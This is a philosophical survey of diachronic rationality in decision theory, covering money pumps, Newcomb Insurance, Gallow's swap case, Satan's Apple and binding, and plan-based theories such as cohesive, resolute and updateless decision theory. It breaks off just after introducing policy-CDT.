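Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. The hiker can decide to cross even if the current would sweep her away. The buyer of the boxes can decide on Monday to refuse both offers, and we can ask whether that decision would be sensible. But it would gain him nothing, because he expects to buy a box on Tuesday whatever he decides on Monday. He can't bring about both refusals by deciding on them, and Hedden thinks it is a category mistake to say that he ought to have refused both offers.

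Decisions may not meet Hedden's own conditions. A frightened hiker might be wrong about whether she could bring herself to decide to cross, just as she might be wrong about whether she could cross. If so, there is less reason to prefer decisions to ordinary bodily acts. But this objection does little to weaken the case against judging sequences, which needs only the claim that options belong to the present. That claim is much easier to accept than the claim that all options are mental. Even if stepping into the water counts as an option, the hiker cannot take tomorrow's step today.

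### Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one, paying each time, until she has the goods she started with but less money. In an example Hedden takes from Dougherty, a person prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She owns one pie of each kind, and she will receive three offers whatever she does. She can swap her cherry pie and 10 cents for a blueberry pie, then a blueberry pie and 10 cents for an apple pie, then an apple pie and 10 cents for a cherry pie. She likes each trade, so she accepts all three and ends up with the same pies and 30 cents less. In older versions she could avoid the loss by refusing the first trade, because the later offers depended on it.

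Most philosophers think preferences like these are irrational, and many give the lost money as the reason. In the best version of the argument Hedden can construct, preferences are irrational if they can leave a person unable to avoid doing something she rationally ought not to do. The pie lover seems to be in that position. If she turns down a trade, she goes against her preference at the time. If she accepts all three, she performs a sequence she ought not to perform, since she would have preferred all along to refuse them all.

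Hedden accepts the principle but denies that she is trapped, because she can accept all three trades without making any decision she ought not to make. The argument requires a verdict on the sequence as well as on each trade, and he thinks there is no verdict on the sequence.

He supports this with a case from Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist and knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20 he would rather sign, whatever he does later, and at 60 he would rather give to the right, whatever he did earlier. He therefore makes both donations, which cancel out, even though at both ages he would prefer to make neither.

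Whether the young man made a mistake depends on details the story leaves out. Suppose he could settle at 20 what his older self would do, and knew it. Then he should have decided both to sign the contract and to give nothing at 60, and if he just signed and left the rest for later, he chose badly at 20. Suppose instead that he thought he had this control but was wrong. He makes the correct decision at 20, but reopens the question at 60 and gives to the right. If he never thought he could control his older self, it made sense to sign at 20 and to give at 60. Hedden finds no bad decision in either of the last two cases. The money goes to the same places in all three, so the donations alone can't show whether he was irrational.

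Hedden compares the nobleman's younger and older selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. Suppose each serves one year if both stay silent and six if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve six years when they could have served one. Philosophers don't usually infer that either prisoner was irrational, or that the two of them together were. Hedden says we should treat a person at two times the same way. The comparison suits the nobleman, whose two selves want different things, but it less obviously suits the buyer of the boxes, who wants money on both days.

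If Hedden is right, the pie lover may still be irrational, but losing 30 cents doesn't show that she is. He sketches a different argument against her, drawing on Niko Kolodny. To have good reasons for all three preferences, she would need more reason to want apple than blueberry, more to want blueberry than cherry, and more to want cherry than apple. These can't all be true, because the first two imply that she has more reason to want apple than cherry. So at least one of her preferences isn't supported by good reasons. This argument would apply to her even if nobody ever offered her a trade.

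Hedden also thinks that perfectly good preferences can lead to ruin. In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into a minute. She goes to hell if she eats infinitely many slices and to heaven if she eats finitely many. Her first priority is to avoid hell, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. No single slice determines whether she eats infinitely many, so she always does better to eat the next one, and she ends up in hell. Few people blame her preferences for this. But the case is unusual, because for every sequence of choices she could make there is a better one. It shows that choosing a worse sequence than one could have isn't always a sign of bad preferences, but it doesn't show that this is never a sign of bad preferences in the short, finite cases that critics use.

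The same treatment applies to diachronic Dutch books. Rosa, who bought three tickets at breakfast and sold one at noon, was sure to lose ten cents. On Hedden's view, we have to find the fault in one of her trades or in her beliefs at one of those times. If she didn't foresee her change of mood, each trade was fair by her own probabilities when she made it. If she did foresee it, and knew that the bookmaker would make his noon offer only to someone who had bought the tickets, she could see at breakfast that buying them would cost her ten cents. Buying them was then an ordinary mistake, which we can identify without judging the sequence. Either way, a supporter of conditionalization needs another argument for it.

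### Norms on reasoning

Even if every decision is made at a single moment, some failures of rationality may occur only over time. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares the argument that they can't to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow moves over a stretch of time, but Zeno concluded that it never moves because it isn't moving at any one instant. Podgorski thinks that some forms of irrationality also occur over a stretch of time. His other example is a policeman's order not to move, which nobody can disobey at an instant.

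Podgorski is replying to an argument by Hedden about belief. Hedden says that what it is rational for a person to believe depends on her perspective, which at any given time consists of her mental states at that time. Podgorski grants this, but points out that people also have a perspective over an interval, which consists of their mental states during it. That perspective can determine whether a person reasoned well during the interval. *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Hlobil 2015) also argues that there are norms across time because there are norms on reasoning.

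Podgorski's norms apply to processes in which one mental state causes another, not to mere changes of mind. If several lightning strikes happened to leave someone with exactly the beliefs her evidence supported, her beliefs would have changed in the right way, but she would not have reasoned. Podgorski also uses this causal requirement to respond to Hedden's second argument, about a machine that destroys a traveller and creates two duplicates of her in different cities. Hedden says we can tell what each duplicate should believe from its present evidence, without knowing whether it is the same person as the traveller. Podgorski answers that his norms depend on how mental states cause one another, which we can know even if we can't decide whether either duplicate is the traveller.

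This seems right about reasoning, but it doesn't justify the test. The buyer finishes one piece of reasoning when he pays on Monday, and if he bought a box on Tuesday, he would do so after a separate piece of reasoning. Both could be faultless. The critic would have to show that the two days together form a process with its own norm, and Podgorski, who is concerned with belief, doesn't argue for that. A defender of Hedden could also accept norms on reasoning but treat them as secondary, saying that a way of reasoning is good if it tends to leave people with better beliefs at each time.

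### Why some sequences look foolish

If no norms govern sequences of choices, we need to explain why certain sequences look foolish. Suppose someone pays a nickel to trade her banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to trade back. She seems to have done something silly, though it is hard to say which trade was wrong. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, Doody (2019) tries to explain this impression without deciding whether such norms exist.

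He compares two game shows. In the first, one box holds a skiing holiday and another a beach holiday, and the contestant knows which is which. She puts a $50 voucher in one box, then chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach holiday, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she imagines the ski slopes, changes her mind, and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.

In the second show, a die roll has decided which box holds a ranch holiday and which holds a cruise. The contestant prefers the ranch, which has a five in six chance of being in box B, so she puts the voucher in B. She then learns that the ranch is in box A, and takes A without the voucher. Both contestants miss out on $50 they could have had, and both acted sensibly given what they believed and wanted at the time, but only the first seems irrational.

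Doody finds the suggestion that the first contestant should have known her own mind weak, because she couldn't control in the first round what she would feel like in the second. In his view, the difference between the two contestants is that the first could have hidden her misfortune. If she had taken the beach holiday and the voucher, it would have looked to the audience as if her plans had worked out. The second contestant couldn't hide hers, because the audience knew the odds and could tell from where she had put the voucher that she had lost a bet.

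He argues that people have a deep desire to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves, because they depend on cooperating with others, and people avoid partners who are unpredictable or keep losing bets. The desire persists even when no one is watching, much as a taste for sweet things persists when the sweetener contains no sugar. If the first contestant has this desire and nothing outweighs it, she makes a mistake in the second round by failing to act on it. Hedden can accept that this is a mistake because it occurs at a single time.

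Doody calls the evolutionary part of this account speculative, though he cites psychological evidence that people work to appear consistent. A more serious difficulty is that defenders of the test deliberately use agents who care only about money. Such an agent has no wish to look good, but she still seems foolish when she pays and gets nothing in return. Doody replies that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about creatures so unlike us. This is fair, and it weakens any argument that relies only on how a sequence looks, but it doesn't affect an argument from a principle about choice that the agent herself accepts.

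### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed gives an argument of this second kind in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. It starts from the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that doing so brings $1,000 more than taking one. As Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, this rests on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle also supports the principle that you should not make a sequence of choices if you know in advance that it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify.

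He then describes a case, Newcomb Insurance, in which CDT leads people to break the second principle. An agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box, which is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if a predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. She is almost certain that his forecast was correct. Before she looks inside, she must choose between the same two bets as in Ahmed's Insurance. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that the predictor was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that he was wrong.

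| Her two choices | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

As before, a sophisticated chooser will bet that the predictor was right, and she knows this when she turns to the boxes. Let q be her probability that he expected her to take one box. Taking one is then worth

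125q − 75(1 − q) = 200q − 75

in dollars, and taking both is worth $25 for certain. So CDT favours one box if q is above a half and both boxes if it is below.

Either way, she does worse than she could have. If she takes one box and bets that he was right, she gets $50 less than she would by taking both and betting that he was wrong, whatever he predicted. If she takes both and bets that he was right, she gets $50 less than she would by taking one and betting that he was wrong. She can work this out before she begins. Ahmed concludes that this leaves the first principle "completely unmotivated", so causal decision theorists can't rely on it to argue for taking both boxes.

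### Control over both choices

Schwarz keeps the first principle and gives up the second. He says the point of the first is that people should make the most of their situation. An alternative that a person can't bring about isn't part of her situation, however good it would be. While she is choosing boxes, she can't also place the bet, so she should treat her later bet as she would another person's act.

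The table supports him to some extent. When the predictor is right and the agent bets that he was, each of her choices is the best she can make, given the other. Suppose he expected one box, and she takes one and bets that he was right, for $125. Changing only her choice of boxes would give her $25, and changing only her bet would give her $75. She reaches $175 only by changing both, and there is no time at which she can do that. Now suppose he expected both boxes, and she takes both and bets that he was right, for $25. Changing only the boxes would leave her with a loss of $75, and changing only the bet with a loss of $25.

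Schwarz admits it is puzzling that a short delay between the two choices should reverse CDT's advice. If the agent made both choices at once, everyone would agree that she faced a single decision among four options, and CDT would tell her not to bet that the predictor was right. With the delay, she still wants the same thing throughout, and she learns nothing between the two steps except what she has just done, which she could have foreseen. Schwarz answers that the table of plans describes her situation correctly only if she controls both acts at the same time, and when the choices are separated she doesn't.

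But the control argument is strongest when the agent will decide again at the second step, and the length of the delay can't be what matters. Hedden points out that almost anything we do, such as buying groceries, is one action and also a series of smaller ones. Someone who decides to go shopping usually carries on to the end without asking at each shelf whether to continue. If a single decision would carry the agent through both steps in the same way, she controls both acts, and the table is the right one to use. So Ahmed's case must be one where she will reconsider the bet, and a critic may reply that she shouldn't reconsider it.

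### Adding a coin

The original case also has a complication that could make the clash between plans and steps look unreal. The agent has no plan that she can adopt and still think best, so there is no good plan for her separate choices to depart from. Suppose she could choose a whole plan. If she settled on taking both boxes and betting against the predictor, she would have to assume that he had foreseen this, and she would then prefer to take one box and bet against him. If she settled on that plan instead, she would have to assume that he had foreseen one box, and she would then prefer to take both. The other two plans are $50 worse than these, whatever he predicted.

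In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz removes this complication by letting her toss a fair coin to choose between one box and two. The predictor can foresee perfectly whether she will toss the coin, but not how it will land. This adds two plans, and the value of each is an average over the coin's two results.

| New plans | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, bet he was right | $75 | −$25 |
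| Toss, bet he was wrong | $125 | $25 |

She can now settle on tossing the coin and betting that he was wrong. She then thinks the opaque box is as likely to hold $100 as to be empty, so she expects $75, and no other plan looks better. If she settled on any other plan, some alternative would look better.

She chooses differently if she decides one step at a time. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, a choice has to look best even to someone who has just decided on it, and if several choices pass this test, the agent should take the one with the highest expectation. At the first step, taking one box passes, because she will go on to bet that the predictor was right and expects $125. Tossing the coin and taking both boxes also pass, with expectations of $75 and $25. So she takes one box, though the only plan she could have adopted was to toss the coin. Her plan and her step-by-step choice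 now really conflict, and Schwarz can explain the conflict only by the difference in control.

On the other hand, the agent who chooses step by step expects $50 more than the one who picks a plan. The planner would be better off if she could not bind her later choice. Departing from the best plan therefore does not always lose money, and a critic who treats it as a failing has to say what is wrong with it in this case.

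But a causal decision theorist shouldn't take much credit for this result. She gets more only because the opaque box is certain to hold $100 for someone who intends to take it alone. Given the same contents in the box, the planner never does worse than she does. Both expect $125 when it is full, and when it is empty the planner expects to gain $25 while she loses $75. Causalists say that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem only because there is more money available to them. By that standard, her extra $50 doesn't show that she chose well either.

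The clash also depends on how one picks between choices that pass the test. Schwarz describes a more permissive version of CDT, which allows any of them. It allows the agent to toss the coin and then bet that the predictor was wrong, as planned. He shows that the permissive version always lets people carry out a plan that it lets them adopt, except in some odd cases where they can't tell what they would do later. But it also allows the agent to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, so it doesn't satisfy Ahmed's principle.

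### A swap for $60

A causal decision theorist may be fairly comfortable so far, since the agent in Newcomb Insurance usually comes out ahead. Gallow describes a case where the agent usually comes out behind. A predictor has filled three boxes, A, B and C, according to which one he thought she would end up with.

| He expected her to end up with | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
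| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

A minus sign means a bill she must pay. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and when he is wrong, he is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. She first chooses a box. An assistant then offers, for $60, to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C or C for A). She knows from the start that the assistant will make this offer.

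Suppose she chose A, and let a be her probability that she will keep it. The chance that the predictor expected A is then 0.1 + 0.7a, the chance that he expected B is 0.8 − 0.7a, and the chance that he expected C is 0.1. Keeping A is worth

−100(0.8 − 0.7a) + 100(0.1) = 70a − 70

and swapping it for B is worth

100(0.1 + 0.7a) − 100(0.1) − 60 = 70a − 60.

Swapping is $10 better whatever a is, so she pays. The boxes are symmetrical, so she would also have paid if she had started with B or C.

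The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, because it is empty 80 per cent of the time and the $100 prizes and $100 losses balance out. She therefore loses $60 on average. She could have had the same box without paying by choosing it first and keeping it. An evidential decision theorist would keep her first box and break even.

This is harder for causalists to explain away than the Adversarial Offer, where Schwarz could say that a rational buyer would remain undecided and never settle on buying a box. Here, swapping looks better to the agent whether she expects to swap or to keep what she has, so deliberating longer won't change her mind. Gallow's argument assumes only that a person choosing between two options should take one that would look better by the causal formula whichever she chose. Many philosophers who have revised CDT in other ways still accept this assumption.

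Gallow accepts that she should pay. He calls her loss a tragedy of the commons within one person. In the usual tragedy, each herder gains by grazing one more animal on shared land, and together they ruin it. Gallow says that an agent who can't bind herself is like a series of agents who can't coordinate, each facing its own decision. They can each choose sensibly and still end up badly off. He also accepts that, given this defence, causalists can't use a sequence of choices to show that EDT is irrational.

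### Selves with a single aim

Schwarz agrees that losing money over a sequence doesn't always reveal a bad choice, but he thinks a tragedy of the commons is the wrong explanation, because it requires people who care about different things. Suppose the two prisoners both wanted to minimize their combined years in prison. If both stay silent the total is two years, if one confesses it is ten, and if both confess it is twelve. Each would then stay silent, whatever he expected the other to do. In Gallow's case, the agent wants as much money as possible at both steps, so her earlier and later selves share a goal, as these prisoners do.

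Her two selves also agree about the swap, at least if the predictor is perfect. If he foresaw that she would swap, her first box holds a bill for $100 and the next one is empty. If he foresaw that she would keep her box, it is empty and the next one holds $100. In either case, swapping leaves her $40 better off after the fee. Someone who reasons this way will want to swap even before she has picked a box.

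She would change her mind if, before picking, she considered each of the three predictions equally likely. She would then conclude that one box is as good as another and that paying $60 to swap is a waste. Schwarz thinks this reasoning overlooks that the predictor arranged the boxes based on which one he expected her to pick first. Schwarz says only that she "arguably" avoids a reversal of preference, which seems appropriately cautious.

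His own explanation is that the set-up favours followers of EDT. If the predictor never makes a mistake, then when an evidential decision theorist who is going to pick A comes in to play, A is empty and B contains $100. When a causal decision theorist who is going to pick A comes in, A contains a bill for $100 and B is empty. The causal decision theorist is therefore in a worse position by the time the assistant offers the swap, and paying $60 is their best option.

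That correctly describes why causalists do worse, but it is a weaker excuse than the one they have in Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem could not have had the million by choosing differently, because it wasn't there. In this case, every player finds an empty box, a box with $100 and a box with a bill, and may take any of them without paying. Schwarz concedes that causalists don't have worse options at the first step. Gallow says that they face the same money, in the same places, as people who would never pay, and this is hard to answer.

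Schwarz's objection shows that the causalist's two selves are not in conflict, but Gallow could drop the comparison with the commons and keep his other claim, that they can't coordinate. People who want the same thing can fail to coordinate. For example, two friends who want only to meet may end up in the worse of two cafés because each expects to find the other there, and neither could improve matters by going to the better one alone. Newcomb Insurance has this structure. By Schwarz's own later argument, the friends are a better comparison than the Prisoner's Dilemma he had used.

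So a shared aim isn't enough to make a sequence something we can judge as a whole. To see what else is needed, we could divide the sequence between two people who share their money. In Newcomb Insurance, Ann picks the boxes and Ben, who has seen her choice, places the bet. They want only to increase the total, they know the same things, and they can't make agreements. If Ann takes one box and Ben bets that the predictor was right, they will probably have $125 when they could have had $175. It is hard to see what either did wrong. Given Ben's bet, taking both boxes would have cost them $100, and given Ann's choice, betting the other way would have cost them $50.

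If Ann and Ben are blameless, the critic has to explain why one person who makes the same two choices is not. Shared aims and information can't be the explanation, since Ann and Ben have both. It would have to be something about being a single person, such as the ability to settle both choices in one decision or a reason to stick to an earlier decision. If we do blame Ann and Ben, then shared aims are enough for the criticism to apply, and a group can be irrational even though every member chose well.

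Gallow's case comes out differently when we divide its choices between two people. Ann picks a box for free, and Ben pays $60 to exchange it for another that she could have picked. Ben is the obvious person to blame, but we can blame him without considering the sequence. An evidential decision theorist thinks his payment is a mistake even if somebody else handed him the first box by accident. A causal decision theorist thinks it is the best he can do with the box he has. They would disagree in the same way if Ben's choice were the only one.

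A critic who wants the sequence itself to count therefore needs a reason that applies to Ben in Newcomb Insurance. Suppose Ann has taken both boxes, which was her part in the combination that pays $175 if the predictor expected one box. Ben is now almost certain that the predictor expected both. He could complete the combination by betting that the predictor was wrong, but he expects that bet to leave them $50 worse off than the other bet would. A single agent who planned both steps and now has only the bet left to place is in the same position. The sequence as a whole is open to criticism only if having planned it gives her a reason to place a bet that she now expects to lose.

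## The view that whole plans should be judged

Some philosophers think that having made a plan can give a person a reason to carry it out, even when another act now looks better. Others go further and think she should do her part in the best plan even if she never made one. Newcomb Insurance is hard to use to decide between these views, because it involves a predictor and the agent has trouble settling on a plan. Satan's Apple, which Hedden used to show that good preferences can lead to ruin, involves no predictor and no uncertainty about the prizes. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, use it and several similar puzzles to argue that Dutch books have no force when infinitely many choices are involved.

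### Eve and the apple

In the version by Arntzenius and colleagues, Eve is expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces of the apple. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes. Satan cuts the apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. Eve values each piece according to its size, so the first is worth ½ to her, the second ¼, and the whole apple 1. Expulsion has a value of −10 for her.

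| What she takes | Worth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The first ten pieces | 0.999 |
| Every piece | −9 |

Piece n adds (½)ⁿ to her total whatever else she takes, and no single piece can make her lose the Garden. If she takes every piece for that reason, she ends up with −9.

Arntzenius and colleagues first suppose that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. In that case, she can reject the reasoning that she should take every piece because each one is worth taking. Similar reasoning does work for someone dressing for a party whose green trousers look better than his other trousers with every shirt and every pair of shoes he owns. If he has finitely many outfits, one of them must be at least as good as all the others, and it must include the green trousers. But the reasoning fails for Eve because she has no best selection, since she can improve any finite one by adding a piece. She would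 do well to pick some large finite number.

If Satan offers Eve the pieces one at a time, it matters how much control she has over her later choices. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she is in much the same position as if she chose them all at once. If she can't bind herself, but thinks that taking the first piece would lead her to take the rest and refusing it would lead her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it. The case is hardest when she can't bind herself and is sure that none of her choices will influence any later one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality then requires her to take every piece, so she is expelled from the Garden.

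They think it doesn't help Eve to resolve to stop after a million pieces, because she can still change her mind after the millionth, and the next piece is still worth having. To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace her successive choices with those of infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who care only about her and decide about one piece each. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should reason the same way about their pieces.

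They therefore blame the disaster on Eve's inability to bind herself, which they don't consider a failure of rationality. Ulysses needed binding because the song would change what he wanted, but Eve needs it even though her desires stay the same. They also reject the suggestion that her choices are rational individually but irrational as a series. People face decisions one at a time, they argue, so a norm that applied only to the series couldn't motivate anyone.

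The binding would have to be extremely strong. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve had even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, and these chances were independent, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

We should be careful about generalizing from this case to ordinary sequences. If the limit were a thousand pieces, eating piece 1,001 would get Eve expelled from the Garden, and she could refuse it on its own merits. Her plan and her separate choices conflict only because no single piece determines whether she is expelled. Still, the case gives some support to Hedden's view of money pumps, because *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve can be money-pumped although their preferences have no obvious defect.

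### Whether the inability to bind is an excuse

Meacham generalizes the diagnosis of Eve's trouble into what he calls the Binding Principle. If a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues don't state the principle in these words, but Meacham reports that they confirmed in correspondence that they hold it. He restricts the principle to theories that don't explicitly mention binding. Otherwise, it would apply to a terrible theory that advised people to maximize expected utility if they could bind themselves and to minimize it if they couldn't, since that theory would harm only people who couldn't.

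In this principle, binding means having extra options. At each choice point, the agent can go straight to the outcome that following a given plan would have produced. This differs from having a strong will, because a strong-willed follower of CDT who planned to depart from CDT and kept to her plan would no longer be a follower of CDT.

The principle would excuse the buyer for paying on Monday, which he does only because he can't bind himself, but not for buying a box in the single Adversarial Offer, where he makes only one choice and the seller has already made her prediction.

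Meacham shows that the principle also affects other disputes, sometimes to causalists' disadvantage. Causalists sometimes answer the complaint that they leave Newcomb's problem poorer by pointing to cases where evidentialists do badly too, such as a version of the problem with two transparent boxes. An evidentialist who could bind herself before looking into the boxes would do well there, so under the principle the case doesn't count against EDT. Causalists can't use the same excuse in the original problem, because the predictor might have made her forecast before they were born, in which case they couldn't affect it by binding themselves. A causalist who uses the principle to excuse Eve therefore loses a good reply to evidentialists.

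The principle also favours CDT in two other disputes. One is about a man who has an appointment with Death in either Damascus or Aleppo. In Reed Richter's version, he starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and has five hours before jackals come out and eat anyone still in the desert. As he walks toward one city, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. If he follows CDT, he wastes four hours doing this and then hurries to the nearer city, all of which he could have foreseen. If he could bind himself to a plan, he would pick a city and keep walking, so under the principle the wasted hours don't count against CDT.

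The other dispute is about whether a theory should recommend itself. If Eve had to choose a rule for dealing with the apple, causal reasoning would lead her to prefer a rule of stopping after 100 pieces to CDT. This apparent problem for CDT disappears if she can bind herself, because she can then follow CDT and commit to stopping.

Meacham thinks we should reject the principle, and he argues by comparison with coin tosses. If the man in the desert could choose a city by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving, and some of the oddities of CDT would go away. That doesn't excuse odd results that arise only for people without such coins, because they face a different problem. Nor do we excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. In the same way, we can't defend the advice Eve receives by pointing out that she would have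 done well if she had had more options.

This seems right, but Arntzenius and colleagues could still offer a more modest excuse. Meacham accepts that if no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, the result shouldn't count against any particular theory. But he denies that Eve's case is like this, and he constructs a theory to show that one can avoid the bad result there without binding.

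### Cohesive decision theory

An agent who follows cohesive decision theory does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start, if she had been able to. Meacham's term for the plans she compares is comprehensive strategies. Such a strategy specifies an act for every decision problem she could ever face, and a decision problem consists of her beliefs at the time, her desires and her options. The value of a strategy S is

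CoEU(S) = Σ ic(wᵢ : S) × iu(wᵢ)

where the wᵢ are the ways the world might be, iu(wᵢ) is the utility she initially gives to each, and ic(wᵢ : S) is her initial probability for it on the supposition that she follows S. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one understands "supposition". She finds a strategy with the highest value and does what it specifies for her present situation.

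She still uses what she has learned. The best strategy might be to carry an umbrella whenever she believes it will rain and to leave it behind otherwise. Her initial beliefs make that strategy best, but whether she takes the umbrella today depends on her present beliefs. She doesn't need a strong will or an actual plan, since she can work out the best strategy at any time.

One might still ask why she should care what seemed likely to her at the start. Meacham replies that if we assume it is reasonable to maximize expected utility by one's current beliefs, we have assumed standard decision theory. He admits that using the beliefs she happened to have first would be arbitrary, and prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. This makes the theory less arbitrary but harder to apply, because philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to start from the same beliefs.

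The theory also has some strange implications. In one of Meacham's examples, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory implies that she should go, even though she expects to drink. Naive Ulysses made much the same mistake when he sailed unbound. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the evidential form of the theory recommends taking one box and leaving behind $1,000 that the agent can see.

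Judging whole plans also gives Eve only limited protection. She has no best strategy, so Meacham allows her any strategy whose value is close enough to the upper limit. Suppose she has taken a million pieces. Stopping now is part of an acceptable strategy, but so is taking the next piece, because she could take two million and then stop. The same is true at every later piece, so she could take them all and lose the Garden without ever doing anything the theory forbids.

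Meacham claims only that his theory permits Eve to stop, whereas under CDT she must go on. This shows that some theories don't force disaster on people who can't bind themselves, which answers the modest excuse. But to be safe, Eve needs a reason to keep to one acceptable strategy instead of moving to another. According to Meacham, the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can supply this reason, at least if she has already planned to stop.

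### McClennen's resolute agent

McClennen's theory is resolute choice, which would have let Ulysses get home without being tied to the mast. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek explains it through three conditions on rational plans that McClennen identified. The first is dynamic consistency. The second is that it shouldn't matter whether the agent carries out a plan in one choice or in several. The third is separability, which says that at any point in a plan, the rest of it is acceptable only if it would be acceptable as a new plan made by someone who had just arrived at that point.

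An agent with stable, standard preferences can satisfy all three conditions, but Ulysses can't. A naive Ulysses violates dynamic consistency. For a sophisticated Ulysses, the number of choices matters, because he would have gone home unbound if a single choice could have settled the whole voyage. A resolute Ulysses violates separability, because he would have steered for the rocks if he had come upon the Sirens without a plan.

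Giving up separability removes the conflict between plan and choice, because the agent's plan helps determine which later choices are acceptable. When Eve has resolved to take a million pieces, she stops there, without having to deny that another piece would be harmless.

McClennen doesn't think that every plan can have this authority. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the agent must be able to defend her plan both when she makes it and when she has to act on it. The defence is that coordinating her choices over time saves resources she values at both times. Eve can offer a similar defence after the millionth piece, because she would lose the Garden if she always reopened the question, but she can't claim that reopening it once, for one more piece, would harm her.

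### Gauthier's test

Gauthier's view comes from the study of cooperation. In an earlier book, *Morals by Agreement*, he argued that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate on fair terms, even when one could gain by not cooperating. According to a review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Derek Parfit objected that an act isn't always rational just because it comes from a disposition that was rational to form.

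In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) instead assesses whole ways of deliberating. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* explains his proposal with an example from David Hume. Two farmers, A and B, would each do better with the other's help at harvest time, and A's crop ripens first. Once B has helped him, A has nothing to gain by helping B in return. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both farmers harvest alone. They would both be better off if A could sincerely assure B that he would return the favour.

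Gauthier proposes that when the time comes, A should compare how well he will do if he keeps the assurance with how well he would have done if he had never given it. If keeping it would leave him worse off than never having given it, he is free to do whatever now suits him best. Otherwise he should keep it. Without the assurance he would have harvested alone and done worse, so he should help B.

We can apply the same test to resolutions. Suppose the buyer resolves on Monday to refuse both of the seller's offers. On Tuesday, his causal estimates make one of the boxes look attractive. But he would have paid 20 cents without the resolution and loses nothing if he keeps to it, so he should refuse the boxes. Similarly, Eve should stop at a million pieces because she would have lost the Garden without her resolution.

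Critics worry that people who choose like this are obeying the "dead hand of the past". This worry is most serious when the agent's preferences have changed. The viewer on her coffee break passes Gauthier's test if she stops after one episode, but halfway through the break, stopping is no longer what she most prefers. Eve and the buyer avoid this problem because their preferences stay the same throughout.

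### Updateless decision theory

In updateless decision theory, the agent follows the plan that was best by her original beliefs, even when later evidence shows that it will turn out badly. A standard example is the counterfactual mugging. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he has predicted that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

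0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. The coin has landed tails, and she now knows that she has no chance of winning anything. Under updateless decision theory she should still hand over $100, even if she first heard about the arrangement after the toss.

Updateless decision theory is close to the evidential version of Meacham's theory. One difference is that its supporters usually describe the agent as a decision procedure, which may run in several places. If the predictor works by simulating her exactly, the same procedure produces her answer and his forecast, so she should choose with both in mind.

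The coin shows how far the members of this family disagree.

| Theory | Plan the agent should follow | What she does on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | One she has adopted and can still defend | Pays only if she had planned to and can still defend it |
| Gauthier's test | One she has adopted, unless she would now be better off never having done so | Keeps her $100 |
| Cohesive decision theory, evidential version | The best by her initial beliefs, whether or not she adopted it | Pays |
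| Updateless decision theory | The same, for every place where her procedure runs | Pays |

Under Gauthier's test she keeps her money after tails even if she resolved before the toss to pay, because carrying out the resolution will cost her $100 and she would have lost nothing had she never made it. It is less clear whether a resolute agent pays, because that depends on whether she may defend the plan, after tails, by pointing to money she could have won on heads.

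### A peppermint and a wife

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a plan-based theory, policy-CDT, as a way to keep a CDT agent from making the payment on Monday. Under policy-CDT, the agent follows the policy she would have liked to commit to at some time before the scenario's first decision. They find the idea promising but hard to state precisely, and they give two examples of the difficulty.

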